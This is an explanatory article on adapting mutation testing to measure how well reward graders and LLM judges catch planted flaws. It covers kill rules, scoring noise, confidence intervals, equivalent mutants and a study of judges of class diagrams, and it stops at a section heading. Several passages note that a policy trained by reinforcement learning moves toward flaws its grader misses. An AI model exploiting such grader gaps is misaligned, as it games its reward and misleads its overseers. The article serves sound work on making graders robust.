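# Mutation testing as a model for validating reward graders

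## Software tests, reward graders and planted faults

Mutation testing measures how good a set of software tests is. An engineer makes many copies of a program, plants one small fault in each, runs the tests on every copy and counts how many faulty copies the tests catch. Computer scientists have studied the method since the 1970s. In 2025 and 2026 researchers began to apply it to graders, the programs and language models that score other language models' answers, often to train those models. The researchers plant faults in a good answer instead of a program and count how many the grader penalizes.

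### What a passing test suite shows

A software test runs part of a program on a chosen input and compares the output with the one the programmer expects. A test suite is a collection of such tests. Teams run the suite after every change to the program and usually treat the change as safe if all the tests pass. But all the tests can also pass when the program has a fault that none of them checks for.

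An ideal test suite would fail every incorrect program. DeMillo (1980), in *Mutation Analysis as a Tool for Software Quality Assurance*, calls such tests adequate and judges them impossible to produce except for very simple programs. He instead requires only that the tests distinguish the program from a finite list of alternatives, chosen to match the errors its author was most likely to make. Mutation testing is a way to generate these alternatives.

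Many teams use a measure that takes less work to compute: coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. But tests can execute a statement without checking its effect. The textbook chapter *Fault-Based Testing* (2007) describes a test suite that executes every statement and still passes after one statement is deleted, because the value computed there makes no difference on the inputs the tests use.

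### One planted fault, start to finish

Suppose a ticket office admits people aged 18 or older, and its program uses the condition `age >= 18`. Two tests check that the program refuses a 17-year-old and admits a 30-year-old. Both pass. Together they run the program's only line and produce both of its outcomes, so coverage is complete.

Now an engineer plants a fault by changing the check to `age > 18`, which wrongly turns away everyone aged exactly 18.

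| Age entered | Expected | Original, `age >= 18` | Mutant, `age > 18` |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| 30 | admit | admit | admit |
| 18 | admit | admit | refuse |

The changed copy is called a mutant. It behaves the same as the original on the inputs 17 and 30, so both tests pass and the mutant survives. A third test, which enters 18 and expects admission, kills the mutant, meaning that the test passes on the original and fails on the mutant. Adding random tests would be a poor substitute, because even a thousand tests at ages other than 18 would leave this mutant alive.

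The tests at 17 and 30 still catch some faults. The test at 17 kills a mutant whose check always admits, and the test at 30 kills one whose check always refuses. The surviving mutant shows where the tests have a gap.

### The procedure

Offutt and Untch, in *Mutation 2000*, describe the procedure as a loop. A tool first creates the mutants by applying mutation operators, which are reusable rules for making one kind of change, such as swapping one comparison sign for another, replacing one variable with another, or deleting a statement. The engineer runs each test on the original program and checks the output. If the output is wrong, the test has found a real bug, and the engineer fixes the program before using that test again. If the output is right, the tool runs the test on every mutant still alive and marks a mutant dead if its output differs from the original's.

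After running the tests, the tool computes a mutation score, the share of the truly faulty mutants that the tests killed. The engineer then reviews the surviving mutants, sets aside any that behave exactly like the original (equivalent mutants, which no test could kill), writes new tests for the rest and repeats the process. Each mutant contains only one small change. This restriction rests on the conjectures that competent programmers write programs close to correct ones and that tests which catch simple faults also catch most complex ones.

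Some mutants are uninformative because any test would catch them, so catching them isn't evidence of a good test suite. The running example in *Fault-Based Testing* is a short C program that converts line endings between Unix, DOS and Macintosh files. If a mutation starts the program's position in the text buffer at 1000 instead of 0, the program behaves differently on every input.

The same program shows why someone has to check the original. One of the chapter's authors used it regularly and believed it correct. For the chapter, they tried a file that mixed DOS and Unix line endings, expecting it to kill a mutant from which they had deleted one statement. The mutant survived because the original failed on such files in the same way. Comparing the output with an independently known correct one would have revealed this fault, which comparing the mutant with the original could not.

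Mutation testing takes a lot of computation. Offutt and Untch write that the number of mutants grows with the number of places where a program refers to data multiplied by the number of data objects it has, and every mutant must run on at least one test. They list this computation, and the labor of sorting through surviving mutants by hand, among the barriers to practical use. Mothra, a toolset from 1987, had 22 mutation operators, but using only five of them gave almost the same coverage as the full set and reduced the computation at least fourfold on small programs and up to fiftyfold on larger ones. Testing only a sample of the mutants can also reduce it. DeMillo reports an experiment on six Cobol programs in which tests built to kill a random tenth of the mutants scored 0.99 or higher on the full set.

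### From error seeding to mutants

Planting faults to measure testing is slightly older than mutation. Around 1970 Gerald Weinberg, a writer on the psychology of programming, suggested hiding random errors in programmers' code and recording how quickly they found them, as a way to train and motivate them. He took the idea from radar surveillance, where the system put artificial aircraft on the screen to keep the operators alert. Harlan Mills of IBM adapted error seeding to estimate how many real errors a program contains. Duran and Wiorkowski later worked out correct confidence limits for this method in *Capture-Recapture Sampling for Estimating Software Error Content* (1981).

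Fault seeding estimates the number of faults in a program the way biologists estimate a fish population, by tagging some fish, releasing them and counting the tags in the next catch. Cameron (2013), in *Fault Seeding and Mutation Adequacy*, gives an example in which an engineer seeds 100 faults and the testers, who do not know where they are, find 73 of them along with 219 real ones. If the testers find real faults at the same rate as seeded ones, the 219 are 73 percent of the total, so the program began with about 300 real faults and 81 remain. If the seeded faults are easier to find than the real ones, the estimate is too low. *Fault-Based Testing* advises against placing much confidence in such figures, but says they are better than a guess.

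Richard Lipton proposed mutation in a class term paper in 1971, but the publication usually cited as the field's beginning is *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978), which offered it to working programmers as a way to save effort in testing. Unlike error seeding, mutation measured the test suite and put each fault in its own copy of the program, so that faults could not hide one another. As Cummings (2019) summarizes the proposal in *Development and Analysis of Mutation Testing*, a mutant that passes the tests shows the programmer that new tests are needed, and the programmer keeps adding them until the suite detects every mutant. This does not require a credible estimate of remaining bugs, since a single surviving mutant already demonstrates a gap in the tests.

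### Graders and their errors

A grader is anything that scores a response. Developers of language models need many graders because they train models partly by reinforcement learning. The model in training, called the policy, writes many responses to a task. The grader gives each response a number, called the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. People read only a small part of what the policy writes, so errors in the grader can affect training without anyone catching them.

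Graders come in several forms. A verifier is a program that checks a result by fixed rules, for instance by comparing a final number with the known answer or running submitted code against a test suite. An LLM judge is a language model that grades another model's output. Developers may simply ask it for a mark out of ten, or they may give it a written list of criteria, called a rubric, which makes it a rubric grader. Rubrics are common for open-ended tasks such as advice or explanation, where no program can check the result.

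*Mubric* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) represents a rubric *R* as a list of weighted criteria. For a task *x* and a response *y*, a judge model *J* scores the response on each criterion, and the weighted scores combine into one overall score, $S_J(x, y; R)$. The same rubric can give a different score with a different judge model, so a planted flaw always tests the rubric and the judge together.

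A grader can pass a bad response (a false accept) or fail a good one (a false reject). If the ticket-office check were a coding exercise with the tests at 17 and 30 as its verifier, the verifier would falsely accept `age > 18` and give the policy that submitted it the full reward. A verifier that compares responses character by character with the reference answer "1/2" would falsely reject "0.5".

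During training, false rejects withhold reward from good work, which slows learning and can push the policy toward whatever format the grader tends to accept. A false accept that the policy can reproduce is often worse, because each update makes the bad response more frequent and raises the average reward, which looks like progress. Planted flaws test only for false accepts. To test for false rejects, an experimenter has to plant harmless changes.

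### The correspondence

Yang and colleagues compare a rubric to a test suite and the response being graded to the program being tested. The analogy extends to graders of every form.

| Software testing | Grading | Role in the experiment |
|---|---|---|
| program | response | what the instrument normally examines |
| test suite | grader | the instrument, and the thing the experiment measures |
| original program | reference response | the starting copy, presumed good |
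| mutant | mutated response | the starting copy with one planted fault |

Mutation testing applies directly to coding tasks with a verifier, because the response is a program and the verifier is a test suite. For other tasks, somebody has to decide what counts as a mutation operator, since a prose explanation has no comparison signs to swap. Yang and colleagues use written instructions that a language model carries out, such as keeping a response's final answer but introducing an invalid step into its reasoning. A language model also checks that the flaw is present and makes the response worse. Like mutation testing in software, this method takes a lot of computation. The judge scores each criterion separately, so ten mutated responses and a ten-item rubric take a hundred scoring calls, not counting those for the reference response or any repeats.

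A small case shows the procedure at work on a rubric. The question is why water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain. The reference response reads: "Air pressure drops with altitude. Water boils when its vapor pressure, which rises with temperature, equals the pressure of the surrounding air. On a mountain that pressure is lower, so water boils at a lower temperature, about 90 °C at 3,000 meters." The rubric gives one point for each of these items that the response contains:

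1. a statement that air pressure is lower on a mountain
2. a reference to vapor pressure
3. an approximate boiling temperature at some altitude

The reference response earns three points out of three. The experimenter then changes one phrase, so that water supposedly boils when its vapor pressure "falls below" the pressure of the surrounding air. This is false and ruins the explanation, since cold water would satisfy the condition. The mutated response still refers to vapor pressure, so a judge that applies item 2 as written gives it full marks and misses the flaw.

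Like the test at age 30, item 2 covers the sentence with the fault but accepts both the right and the wrong version. If the experimenter rewrites the item to require "a statement that water boils when its vapor pressure equals the surrounding air pressure", the mutated response drops to two points, which kills the mutant, as the test at age 18 did in the ticket office. A judge who knows physics well might have withheld the point under the old wording too, but another might not, and a rubric is weak if its score depends on which judge applies it.

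The analogy is doubtful in several places. A test of an ordinary program gives the same result each time, but a language model's verdicts vary from run to run, so Yang and colleagues score each apparent miss three times and take the majority. Two programs are the same if they give the same output on every input, but nobody has an executable definition of "same quality" for two explanations. The reference response may contain flaws of its own, especially when a language model writes it, as in Yang and colleagues' procedure. A policy trained on a grader's scores also moves toward whatever the grader fails to penalize, including flaws that nobody planted, whereas a program does not change in response to its tests.

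## When a grader has caught a flaw, and how the mutation score is computed

In software testing, any difference from the original program's output counts as killing a mutant, so testers rarely argue about whether a test killed one. A grader's score, however, can change between runs on an identical response, and a real flaw may lower it a lot, a little, or on only one criterion. Before planting any flaws, the experimenter therefore has to choose a kill rule, which defines what change in the grader's output counts as a catch.

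### Four kill rules

There are four obvious candidates.

- Pass mark: the grader passes the reference response and fails the mutated one.
- Total drop: the mutated response's overall score is at least a set amount below the reference's.
- Item drop: the score on at least one rubric item falls by at least a set amount.
- Naming: the grader's written comments identify the planted flaw.

A response in Yang and colleagues' appendix shows how far these can disagree. The task is to estimate how many words people speak on Earth each day and explain the reasoning. The reference response assumes that 6 billion people each talk for an hour a day at 130 words a minute. It calculates 130 × 60 = 7,800 words per person, for a total of about 47 trillion. The planted flaw changes every 7,800 to 78,000 but leaves the total alone, so the multiplication is wrong and the total no longer follows from the words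 per person.

The judge scored both versions from 0 to 4 on each of seven items and converted the weighted total to a scale of 100. The reference scored 100. The mutated response scored 82.35 because it lost all four points on the arithmetic item. The judge commented that 6 billion times 78,000 is 468 trillion, not 47 trillion. The table's pass mark of 80 is an assumption for illustration. The thresholds come from Yang and colleagues, who count a flaw as caught if the score drops by at least 8 points overall or 2 points on an item.

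| Kill rule | Condition | Mutated response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass mark | total below 80 | 82.35 | survives |
| Total drop | at least 8 points below the reference | 17.65 below | killed |
| Item drop | some item at least 2 points lower | 4 points lower | killed |
| Naming | comment identifies 130 × 60 = 78,000 as wrong | comment criticizes the next multiplication | survives |

The outcomes also depend on the thresholds. A pass mark of 85 would kill this mutated response, but a required total drop of 20 points would let it survive. The two drop rules can also disagree. The weights in this rubric add up to 17, so a flaw that cost three points on an item of weight 1 would lower the total by only 4.4, and only the item rule would register it. A flaw that cost one point on each of several items with a combined weight of 6 would lower the total by 8.8 without moving any item by two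 points, so only the total rule would register it.

The right rule for deciding whether a grader has caught a flaw depends on how its output is used. If training converts the grade to pass or fail, what matters is whether the flaw moves the answer below the pass mark, and here the flawed estimate would earn the same reward as the correct one. If the policy receives the number itself, the drop in the total score matters, because the item scores and comments don't reach the policy. A drop in an item score is useful for diagnosis, since it shows which criterion's score changed. If a person will act on the comments, it matters whether they name the flaw. Here, a reader who trusted the comment would wrongly change 47 trillion to 468 trillion, although the stated assumptions give 47 trillion.

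All four rules need the reference response as a control. The pass-mark rule requires the reference to pass because a grader that failed everything would also fail every mutated response. A grader that reports flaws in everything creates the same problem for the naming rule.

### Noise and repeated scoring

The simplest way to measure a grader's noise is to score an unchanged copy of the reference response as if it were a mutant. Any kill is then false. If the kill rule registers a drop in 10 percent of many such runs, about one in ten of the flaws that the grader overlooks would count as caught by chance.

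Scoring each mutated response three times and taking the majority reduces this. If a single run registers a drop with probability *p*, and the runs are independent, at least two of three runs do so with probability

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3.$$

For *p* = 0.10 that is 0.027 + 0.001 = 0.028, so false kills fall from 10 percent to 2.8 percent.

Yang and colleagues save work by repeating the scoring only for apparent misses, so a miss can become a kill but a kill is never rechecked. An unchanged copy has a 10 percent chance of a false kill in the first run and, if it is missed there, a 2.8 percent chance in the majority vote. Its total chance of a false kill is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.028 = 0.125, which is worse than scoring once.

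The same arithmetic applies to flaws that the grader notices only some of the time.

| Chance of a drop in one run | Single run | Majority of three for all | Majority of three for survivors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% (no flaw present) | 10% | 2.8% | 12.5% |
| 30% (flaw usually missed) | 30% | 21.6% | 45.1% |
| 70% (flaw usually caught) | 70% | 78.4% | 93.5% |

A majority vote on every response pushes each verdict toward what the grader does most of the time. Regrading only the survivors raises every figure, so a mutation score computed this way would be too high. Yang and colleagues use this method to choose which flaws a language model should repair the rubric against, and it suits that purpose because it keeps one lucky score from prompting a needless edit.

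Applying the same majority-of-three rule to every response need not triple the number of runs. If the first two runs agree, a third cannot change the majority, so the experimenter can skip it. If each run has a 10 percent chance of a drop, the first two disagree 18 percent of the time, and the average is 2.18 runs per response.

Under an item-drop rule, every item is another chance for a false kill. If each item independently has a 2 percent chance of a spurious two-point drop, a rubric of ten separately scored items will show at least one such drop in 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18 percent, of runs. A longer rubric can therefore earn a higher mutation score through noise alone. Errors in the reference score also matter, because every mutant is compared with it. If the judge happens to score the reference too low, the measured drop shrinks for every mutant. Averaging several scores of the reference makes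 this less likely.

An experimenter who knows the false-kill rate *f* can correct for it. If the grader really detects a share *d* of the flaws, and noise kills a share *f* of the rest, the observed score is *M* = *d* + (1 − *d*)*f*, so

$$d = \frac{M - f}{1 - f}.$$

When *f* is 12.5 percent, an observed score of 80 percent gives a corrected score of about 77 percent, and an observed score of 30 percent gives 20 percent. The correction is largest for the weakest graders, which an experimenter most needs to identify.

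Repeating the grading removes only the errors that vary from run to run. Under an earlier wording of the arithmetic item, Yang and colleagues' judge gave the flawed word count full marks in the first run and in all three repeats, so more runs probably would not have helped.

### The score and its uncertainty

The mutation score is a fraction, and most of the difficulty lies in what goes underneath. Wang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Boosting LLMs for Mutation Generation*, define it for software as

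$$MS = \frac{|K|}{|C - D - E|},$$

where *K* is the set of killed mutants, *C* the mutants that compile, *D* the duplicates (identical to the original or to another mutant) and *E* the equivalent mutants. No general procedure can decide whether a mutant is equivalent, so in practice they leave *E* out, on the ground that such mutants are few. For a grader, *C* becomes the mutated responses that really contain the intended flaw, and *E* the changes that turn out to be harmless. Harmless changes are harder to recognize in prose than in code, so leaving *E* out is harder to justify there.

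Duplicates matter when a language model plants the flaws. In Wang, Deng and colleagues' experiments on Java programs, an earlier tool based on a language model produced about one duplicate in every eight mutants, and their own method cut this to fewer than one in twenty. Two mutated essays will rarely match word for word, but they may well contain the same flaw phrased differently, and counting exact copies would miss such duplicates.

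Suppose an experimenter plants 40 flaws in responses, discards 4 that repeat others and 6 that proved harmless, and finds that the grader caught 24 of the remaining 30. The score is 80 percent. Thirty flaws are a small sample of all those the experimenter could have planted, so the score needs a confidence interval. The Wilson interval suits proportions from small samples. For an observed score *p̂* on *n* mutants it runs between the two values of

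$$\frac{\hat p + \dfrac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n} + \dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \dfrac{z^2}{n}},$$

with *z* = 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For 24 kills out of 30 it runs from 63 to 90 percent. For 160 out of 200, the same score, it runs from 74 to 85.

Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because the formula treats the mutants as independent. Ten flaws planted in one response share a topic, a rubric and a reference score, so the grader tends to catch or miss them together. Suppose the 200 mutants come from 20 reference responses with ten flaws each, and outcomes within a response have a correlation of 0.2. The standard correction divides the sample size by 1 + 9 × 0.2 = 2.8, leaving the equivalent of about 71 independent mutants and an interval from 69 to 88 percent. Using more reference responses with fewer flaws in each would give a more precise score for the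 same number of grading calls.

### Easy and redundant mutants

A narrow interval doesn't help if the mutants are too easy to kill. In the ticket office example, the correct condition is `age >= 18` and the two tests use ages 17 and 30. Suppose there are four mutants: `age > 18`, `age >= 17`, one that always refuses and one that always admits. The tests kill all but the first and score 75 percent. Adding six more mutants, with conditions from `age >= 40` to `age >= 45`, raises the score to 90 percent, because all six wrongly refuse the 30-year-old. The test suite has not changed, and it still misses the error at age 18.

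The six additions are redundant in a sense that software researchers have defined precisely. One mutant subsumes another if at least one test kills the first and every test that kills the first also kills the second. Only a test at age 18 can kill `age > 18`, and that test would also kill the mutant that always refuses and all six additions, so `age > 18` subsumes those seven. Similarly, `age >= 17` subsumes the mutant that always admits. The two subsuming mutants form a minimal set, on which the tests at 17 and 30 score 50 percent.

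Ammann, Delamaro and Offutt (2014), in *Establishing Theoretical Minimal Sets of Mutants*, warn that redundant mutants can inflate the mutation score, and show how to reduce a set of mutants efficiently to a minimal one. The minimal set depends on the tests used, because a new test may kill one mutant without killing another that the first had seemed to subsume. *Generalized Mutant Subsumption* examines programs that fail on some inputs, for instance by never finishing or by dividing by zero, and finds that different ways of comparing such failures lead to different minimal sets.

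The definition carries over to graders if one planted flaw is said to subsume another when every grader that catches the first also catches the second. A paragraph about football inserted into an answer about boiling water is likely to be redundant, because any grader that notices a subtle error in the physics should notice the football too. But computing a minimal set is less reliable for graders than for tests. Noisy verdicts can break the "every grader" condition by chance, and with only a handful of graders, some flaws will appear to subsume others by coincidence. Changing the kill rule would also change which flaws appear redundant. Until someone has verdicts from many graders, a separate score for each mutation operator is the more practical safeguard, since it at least shows which operators every grader handles.

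### A test of judges that read class diagrams

*Breaking Models to Test the Judge* (Delcourt, Ben Chaaben and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of this kind and compares mutation testing of LLM judges with human annotation. Each judge receives a domain class diagram and a text describing the system, and lists the places where the diagram doesn't fit the text. A domain class diagram shows the concepts in some area (for a library, perhaps books, members and loans), their attributes and the relationships between them.

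The researchers wrote eleven mutation operators. Five are fixed rules that a program applies, such as deleting a class. The other six need a language model to invent a believable addition. The team applied each operator once to each of 50 diagram-text pairs. Experts at several universities had made 45 of the pairs, with about 54 elements per diagram, and the team wrote five easier ones with about 24. Three of the 550 combinations were impossible, for instance because a diagram had no attributes to delete, which left 547 mutants. Each mutant came with a short description of its flaw, such as "the class Library is missing".

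They tested three models as judges: Google's small open model gemma4:e4b and OpenAI's gpt-5-mini and gpt-5.3-codex, each with a brief prompt and a more detailed one. Each of the six configurations judged every mutant once, for 3,282 judgments in all.

A judge kills a mutant by naming its flaw, which is checked automatically. A small language model converts the description of the flaw and each of the judge's complaints into sentence embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for sentences with similar meanings. The mutant counts as killed if the cosine similarity between the description and any one complaint is at least 0.55. The researchers chose this threshold by labeling 209 judgments by hand. In that set, the judge had really named the flaw in 86 percent of the automatic kills, and the method found 95 percent of the real kills. If the same error rates held throughout, the published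 overall kill ratio of 82.4 percent would correspond to about 75 percent of flaws really named (0.824 × 0.86 / 0.95). This adjustment is rough because all 209 judgments came from gpt-5-mini, and other judges may phrase their complaints differently.

Kill ratios varied widely by operator.

| Planted change | Kill ratio |
|---|---|
| Remove a class | 72.6% |
| Remove an attribute | 62.3% |
| Remove a relationship | 72.8% |
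| Add an irrelevant relationship | 77.5% |
| Reverse a relationship | 76.3% |
| Add a technical class, such as a database component | 86.6% |
| Add a technical attribute | 92.6% |
| Add a plausible class that the text does not justify | 76.5% |
| Add a plausible attribute that the text does not justify | 77.2% |
| Add a class from an unrelated domain | 95.8% |
| Add an attribute from an unrelated domain | 97.8% |

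The judges were worst at noticing when something was missing. The three removal operators average 69 percent, and the seven that add something average 86. To notice a missing attribute, a judge has to check each item in the text against the diagram, while something out of place is visible in the diagram itself. Additions from unrelated domains are especially easy to spot. Delcourt and colleagues suggest keeping them as a separate sanity check, since they can make a judge look better than it is at catching subtler flaws. Without the two operators that make these additions, the overall average falls from 80.7 to 77.2 percent.

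The 80.7 percent average across operators does not match the published overall ratio of 82.4 percent. Unequal numbers of mutants per operator cannot account for the gap, because only three of 550 combinations were missing. Even if all three came from the operator with the lowest ratio, the weighted average would reach only 80.8. The ratios by model (73.4, 86.6 and 87.1 percent) and by prompt (77.7 and 87.0) both average 82.4, so only the ratios by operator disagree with the overall figure. One set of figures must contain an error or come from different data. The gap is about 50 of the 3,282 judgments, too small to affect the contrast between absences and additions.

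The researchers also inspected 79 mutants that had looked difficult in pilot runs. They confirmed 69 as real degradations and found that the change did little harm in the other 10. They kept all 79, which may have slightly lowered the scores of good judges.

### What the human annotators found

For the comparison, the six configurations judged ten unmodified diagrams, five easy and five chosen at random from the expert set, and produced 428 complaints. Two of four annotators trained in this kind of modeling labeled each complaint valid, invalid or uncertain, and another annotator settled disagreements and uncertain cases. The annotators initially agreed on only 65 percent of complaints. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32. Each configuration's precision is the share of its complaints whose final label was valid.

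Precision and kill ratio ranked the models in the same order, and the detailed prompt beat the brief one on both measures, with 48.6 percent precision against 26.9. But the gaps between models were very different on the two measures. The precision of gpt-5.3-codex was 63.7 percent and that of gpt-5-mini was 35.5, while their kill ratios were 87.1 and 86.6 percent, a difference of about five judgments in more than a thousand. An engineer comparing only kill ratios would have had little reason to choose gpt-5.3-codex over gpt-5-mini unless it was cheaper.

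Across the six configurations, the correlation between precision and kill ratio was 0.624, which Delcourt and colleagues call moderate to strong. The two measures also ordered 11 of the 15 possible pairs of configurations the same way. Six points are too few to support much of a conclusion. The usual 95 percent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about −0.38 to 0.95, so the data are compatible with a close relationship, none, or a moderately negative one. A correlation on six points has to exceed 0.81 to differ from zero at the usual 5 percent level. If one of the two rankings were random, it would agree with the other on 11 or more pairs 13.6 percent of the time. The six configurations also aren't fully separate cases, since they combine three models with two prompts.

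A stronger correlation might not be expected anyway, because the two measures concern different errors. The kill ratio is the share of planted flaws a judge finds, while precision is the share of its complaints that are valid. A judge can raise its kill ratio by complaining more, because one match is enough for a kill and each additional complaint is another chance to come close enough to the description of the planted flaw. Suppose each irrelevant complaint has a 5 percent chance of reaching the similarity threshold. Then 11 irrelevant complaints, about the average number of complaints the judges made on the expert diagrams, would produce at least one match 43 percent of the time, and 20 would do so 64 percent of the time. Delcourt and colleagues also identify this advantage for verbose judges, and gpt-5-mini fits this pattern, with a high kill ratio and many unsupported complaints. Verbosity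 can't fully explain the kill ratios, though, because the judges complained much less about the easy diagrams and still caught more of the flaws planted in them.

To control for this, the naming rule could also require a run of the judge on the unmodified diagram. A kill would count only if a complaint about the mutant matches the flaw and no complaint about the original does. A judge that says every diagram is missing an attribute would then get no credit for a deleted attribute. A separate run on the original for every mutant would double the number of judgments, but one run, or a few, on each original could serve all eleven of its mutants.

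### Whether a higher score means more real faults caught

Software researchers have studied the question those six points leave open with much larger samples. Just (2014), in *Are mutants a valid substitute for real faults in software testing?*, examined 357 real faults that developers had fixed in five open-source Java programs, and found that test suites that killed more mutants also detected more real faults, independently of code coverage. But the study did not hold the number of tests fixed. A larger suite kills more mutants and catches more real faults because it contains more tests, so the two would rise together even if mutants were unrelated to real faults.

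Papadakis, Shin and colleagues (*Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?*, 2018) repeated the analysis while controlling for test suite size. They used 231 of the same Java faults and 68 more from four C programs. For each fault they pooled the developers' tests with automatically generated ones and drew 10,000 random test suites of varying size, then 10,000 more at each of several fixed sizes. When suite size varied, most correlations between mutation score and detection of the real fault lay between 0.35 and 0.75. When it was fixed, they fell to between about 0.05 and 0.20.

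The researchers then took the 10 percent of suites with the highest mutation scores at each size and compared them with all suites of that size. Where the difference was statistically significant, the high-scoring suites were on average 11 percentage points more likely to detect the Java faults and 46 points more likely to detect the C faults. The difference was not significant for 93 of the 231 Java faults and 9 of the 68 C faults. So a high score did help at a given size, but mostly near the top of the range, and a correlation over the whole range doesn't show this.

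They also examined the mutants for an explanation. For half of the Java faults, nearly the same tests detected the fault and at least one mutant. But only about 1 percent of all mutants were even moderately similar to the fault in this way. The rest still counted toward the score, so the score depended mainly on mutants that had little to do with the fault.

Chen, Gopinath and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting the Relationship Between Fault Detection, Test Adequacy Criteria, and Test Set*, reject holding suite size fixed. They argue that size is neither a confounding variable nor something an experimenter should manipulate. Engineers who test toward a goal add a test when they find a gap, so suites that meet more of the goal are normally larger. Earlier work had found that large suites with low scores and small suites with high scores hardly occur in practice, and drawing tests at random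 to a fixed size does not resemble how anyone builds a suite. Chen and colleagues agree that the fixed-size design responds to a real problem. Their suites built to kill every mutant detected more faults than their suites built to cover all the code, but were also much larger, and that comparison alone could not show whether the mutants or the extra tests explained the difference.

The dispute is mainly about what a mutation score measures. Papadakis and colleagues' own results support using mutation to find the next test to write. The score is much weaker for ranking existing test suites, unless they are of similar size.

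A grader's size can mean the number of items in its rubric, the number of scoring runs, or the number of complaints a judge lists. In the class-diagram study, the length of the lists varied freely between configurations, so a higher kill ratio could reflect better judgment or just more complaints. An experimenter comparing two rubrics can give them the same number of items and runs. Chen and colleagues' objection would apply, however, to a rubric extended item by item to catch surviving flaws, because the method itself produces the extra length. The fair comparison there is with a rubric of equal length whose extra items came from another source, such as a language model asked to add criteria without seeing any of the flaws.

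## Planted flaws that turn out to be harmless

The denominator of the mutation score is the number of faulty mutants, which is hard to establish because some planted changes do no harm. A test suite should let harmless mutants survive, so counting them as misses makes the tests look worse than they are.

This function returns the largest number in a list of whole numbers:

```python
def largest(numbers):
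    best = numbers[0]
    for n in numbers:
        if n > best:
            best = n
    return best
```

In a function that returns the largest number in a list, a mutation operator changes `n > best` to `n >= best`. The mutant also replaces `best` when it meets an equal number, but replacing 7 with 7 makes no difference. Both versions return the same result for every list, so no test can tell them apart. Kushigian, Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *Equivalent Mutants in the Wild*, describe equivalent mutants as semantically identical to the original. Equivalence depends on what the program has to return. If the function returned the position of the largest number, the mutant would give the last of several tied positions instead of the first, and a test on the list 7, 7 would kill it.

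Equivalent mutants are harder to recognize in real programs. *Covering and Uncovering Equivalent Mutants* (Schuler and Zeller, 2012) describes a mutation in XStream, a Java library that converts objects to XML. The mutation changes an "and" to an "or" in a condition, so the condition can be true where it used to be false. But the program evaluates the condition only when a certain variable is true, and the one place that sets the variable to true does so only if the original condition holds. Both versions are therefore true whenever the program reaches the condition, which a reader can't tell from the changed line alone.

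### Why no procedure can find them all

A mutant is not equivalent if its output differs from the original program's on even one input, so proving equivalence takes an argument that covers every possible input, and sometimes nobody has one. For example, if a function checks whether an even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes, a mutant that always returns true is equivalent if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. Nobody has proved the conjecture, which dates from 1742.

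A tool that settled every such case cannot exist. Suppose it did, and let `H` be any program at all.

```python
def f():
    H()
    return 0
```

The mutant returns 1 instead of 0. If `H` eventually finishes, the two versions return different numbers. If `H` runs forever, neither version returns anything, so they behave identically. The tool's answer would therefore reveal whether `H` ever finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide this for all programs. Limiting the tool to small mutations would not help, since changing a 0 to a 1 is about as small as a mutation gets. The usual reference for this problem in testing is *Two notions of correctness and their relation to testing* (Budd and Angluin, 1982).

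The proof rules out only a tool that is right about every mutant. Programs and people can still recognize many equivalent mutants, though this takes time.

### How common they are and what they cost

Schuler and Zeller drew 20 surviving mutants at random from each of seven open-source Java programs and examined all 140 by hand. They called a mutant non-equivalent only after writing a test that killed it. Sixty-three of the 140 (45 percent) were equivalent. Classifying one mutant took 14 minutes and 28 seconds on average, and the slowest took 130 minutes.

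The seven programs had 52,117 mutants in code that the tests executed, and the tests killed 78 percent of them. One person would need about 2,700 hours to sort the roughly 11,200 survivors at the same pace. If 45 percent of the survivors were equivalent, excluding those would raise the score from 78 to about 87 percent.

Equivalent mutants were only 7.39 percent of all the mutants, but their share of the survivors grows as a test suite improves. If 10 of 100 mutants are equivalent, a suite that kills 50 leaves 50 survivors, a fifth of them equivalent. A suite that kills 80 leaves 20, half of them equivalent. A perfect suite kills 90, and examining the 10 survivors wastes the engineer's time because all of them are equivalent. Likewise, as a grader improves, harmless changes will make up a larger share of its apparent misses.

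The share of equivalent mutants also depends on the mutation operators. Among the sampled mutants, 56 percent of those that changed a constant or an arithmetic operator were equivalent, against 27 percent of those that negated a condition or removed a method call. Schuler and Zeller also tried a shortcut that treats a mutant as probably non-equivalent if it changes which statements run, or how often. Three quarters of the mutants this rule picked out were non-equivalent, but it found only 56 percent of all the non-equivalent ones.

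A method that takes less work is Trivial Compiler Equivalence, which Mike Papadakis and three colleagues presented in 2015. It compiles the original and the mutant and compares the resulting files. Compilers simplify code as they translate it, so some differences in the source disappear. If the two files are identical, the programs must behave identically, and nobody has to read the code. If the files differ, the result is inconclusive, because different compiled code can still compute the same results.

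### From the same behavior to the same quality

A mutant of a program either behaves the same as the original or does not, even when nobody can find out which. A changed written response is equivalent if it is just as good as the original, and that can depend on what the reader wanted. The reference response about boiling water ended with "about 90 °C at 3,000 meters", which an experimenter might change in several ways.

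| New wording | Is the response worse? |
|---|---|
| "roughly 90 °C at 3,000 meters" | no |
| "about 9 °C at 3,000 meters" | yes |
| "about 88 °C at 3,000 meters" | depends on how much precision the task needs |
| phrase deleted | depends on whether the reader wanted a figure |

The last two rows depend on what the response is for, which someone has to decide because more research would not settle it. The rubric in that example gives a point for a boiling temperature, but the experimenter can't use it to decide, since the experiment is testing the rubric. People also disagree about such judgments, as the annotators in the class-diagram study did.

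Software testers know a wider version of this difficulty as the oracle problem. An oracle is an independent way to decide whether an output is correct, and many programs have no easy one. Mutation testing of software mostly avoids the problem, because the original program serves as the standard and the tool only has to detect a different output. When testing a grader, a difference is not enough, because a changed response may be no worse than the reference. The experimenter needs independent evidence that it is worse before counting a high score as the grader's mistake.

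Researchers have obtained that evidence by finding an input that exposes the fault, by inspecting what a response changed, and by planting the flaw with a rule simple enough to check mechanically. Each method works for a different kind of response.

### Counting only faults that some input exposes

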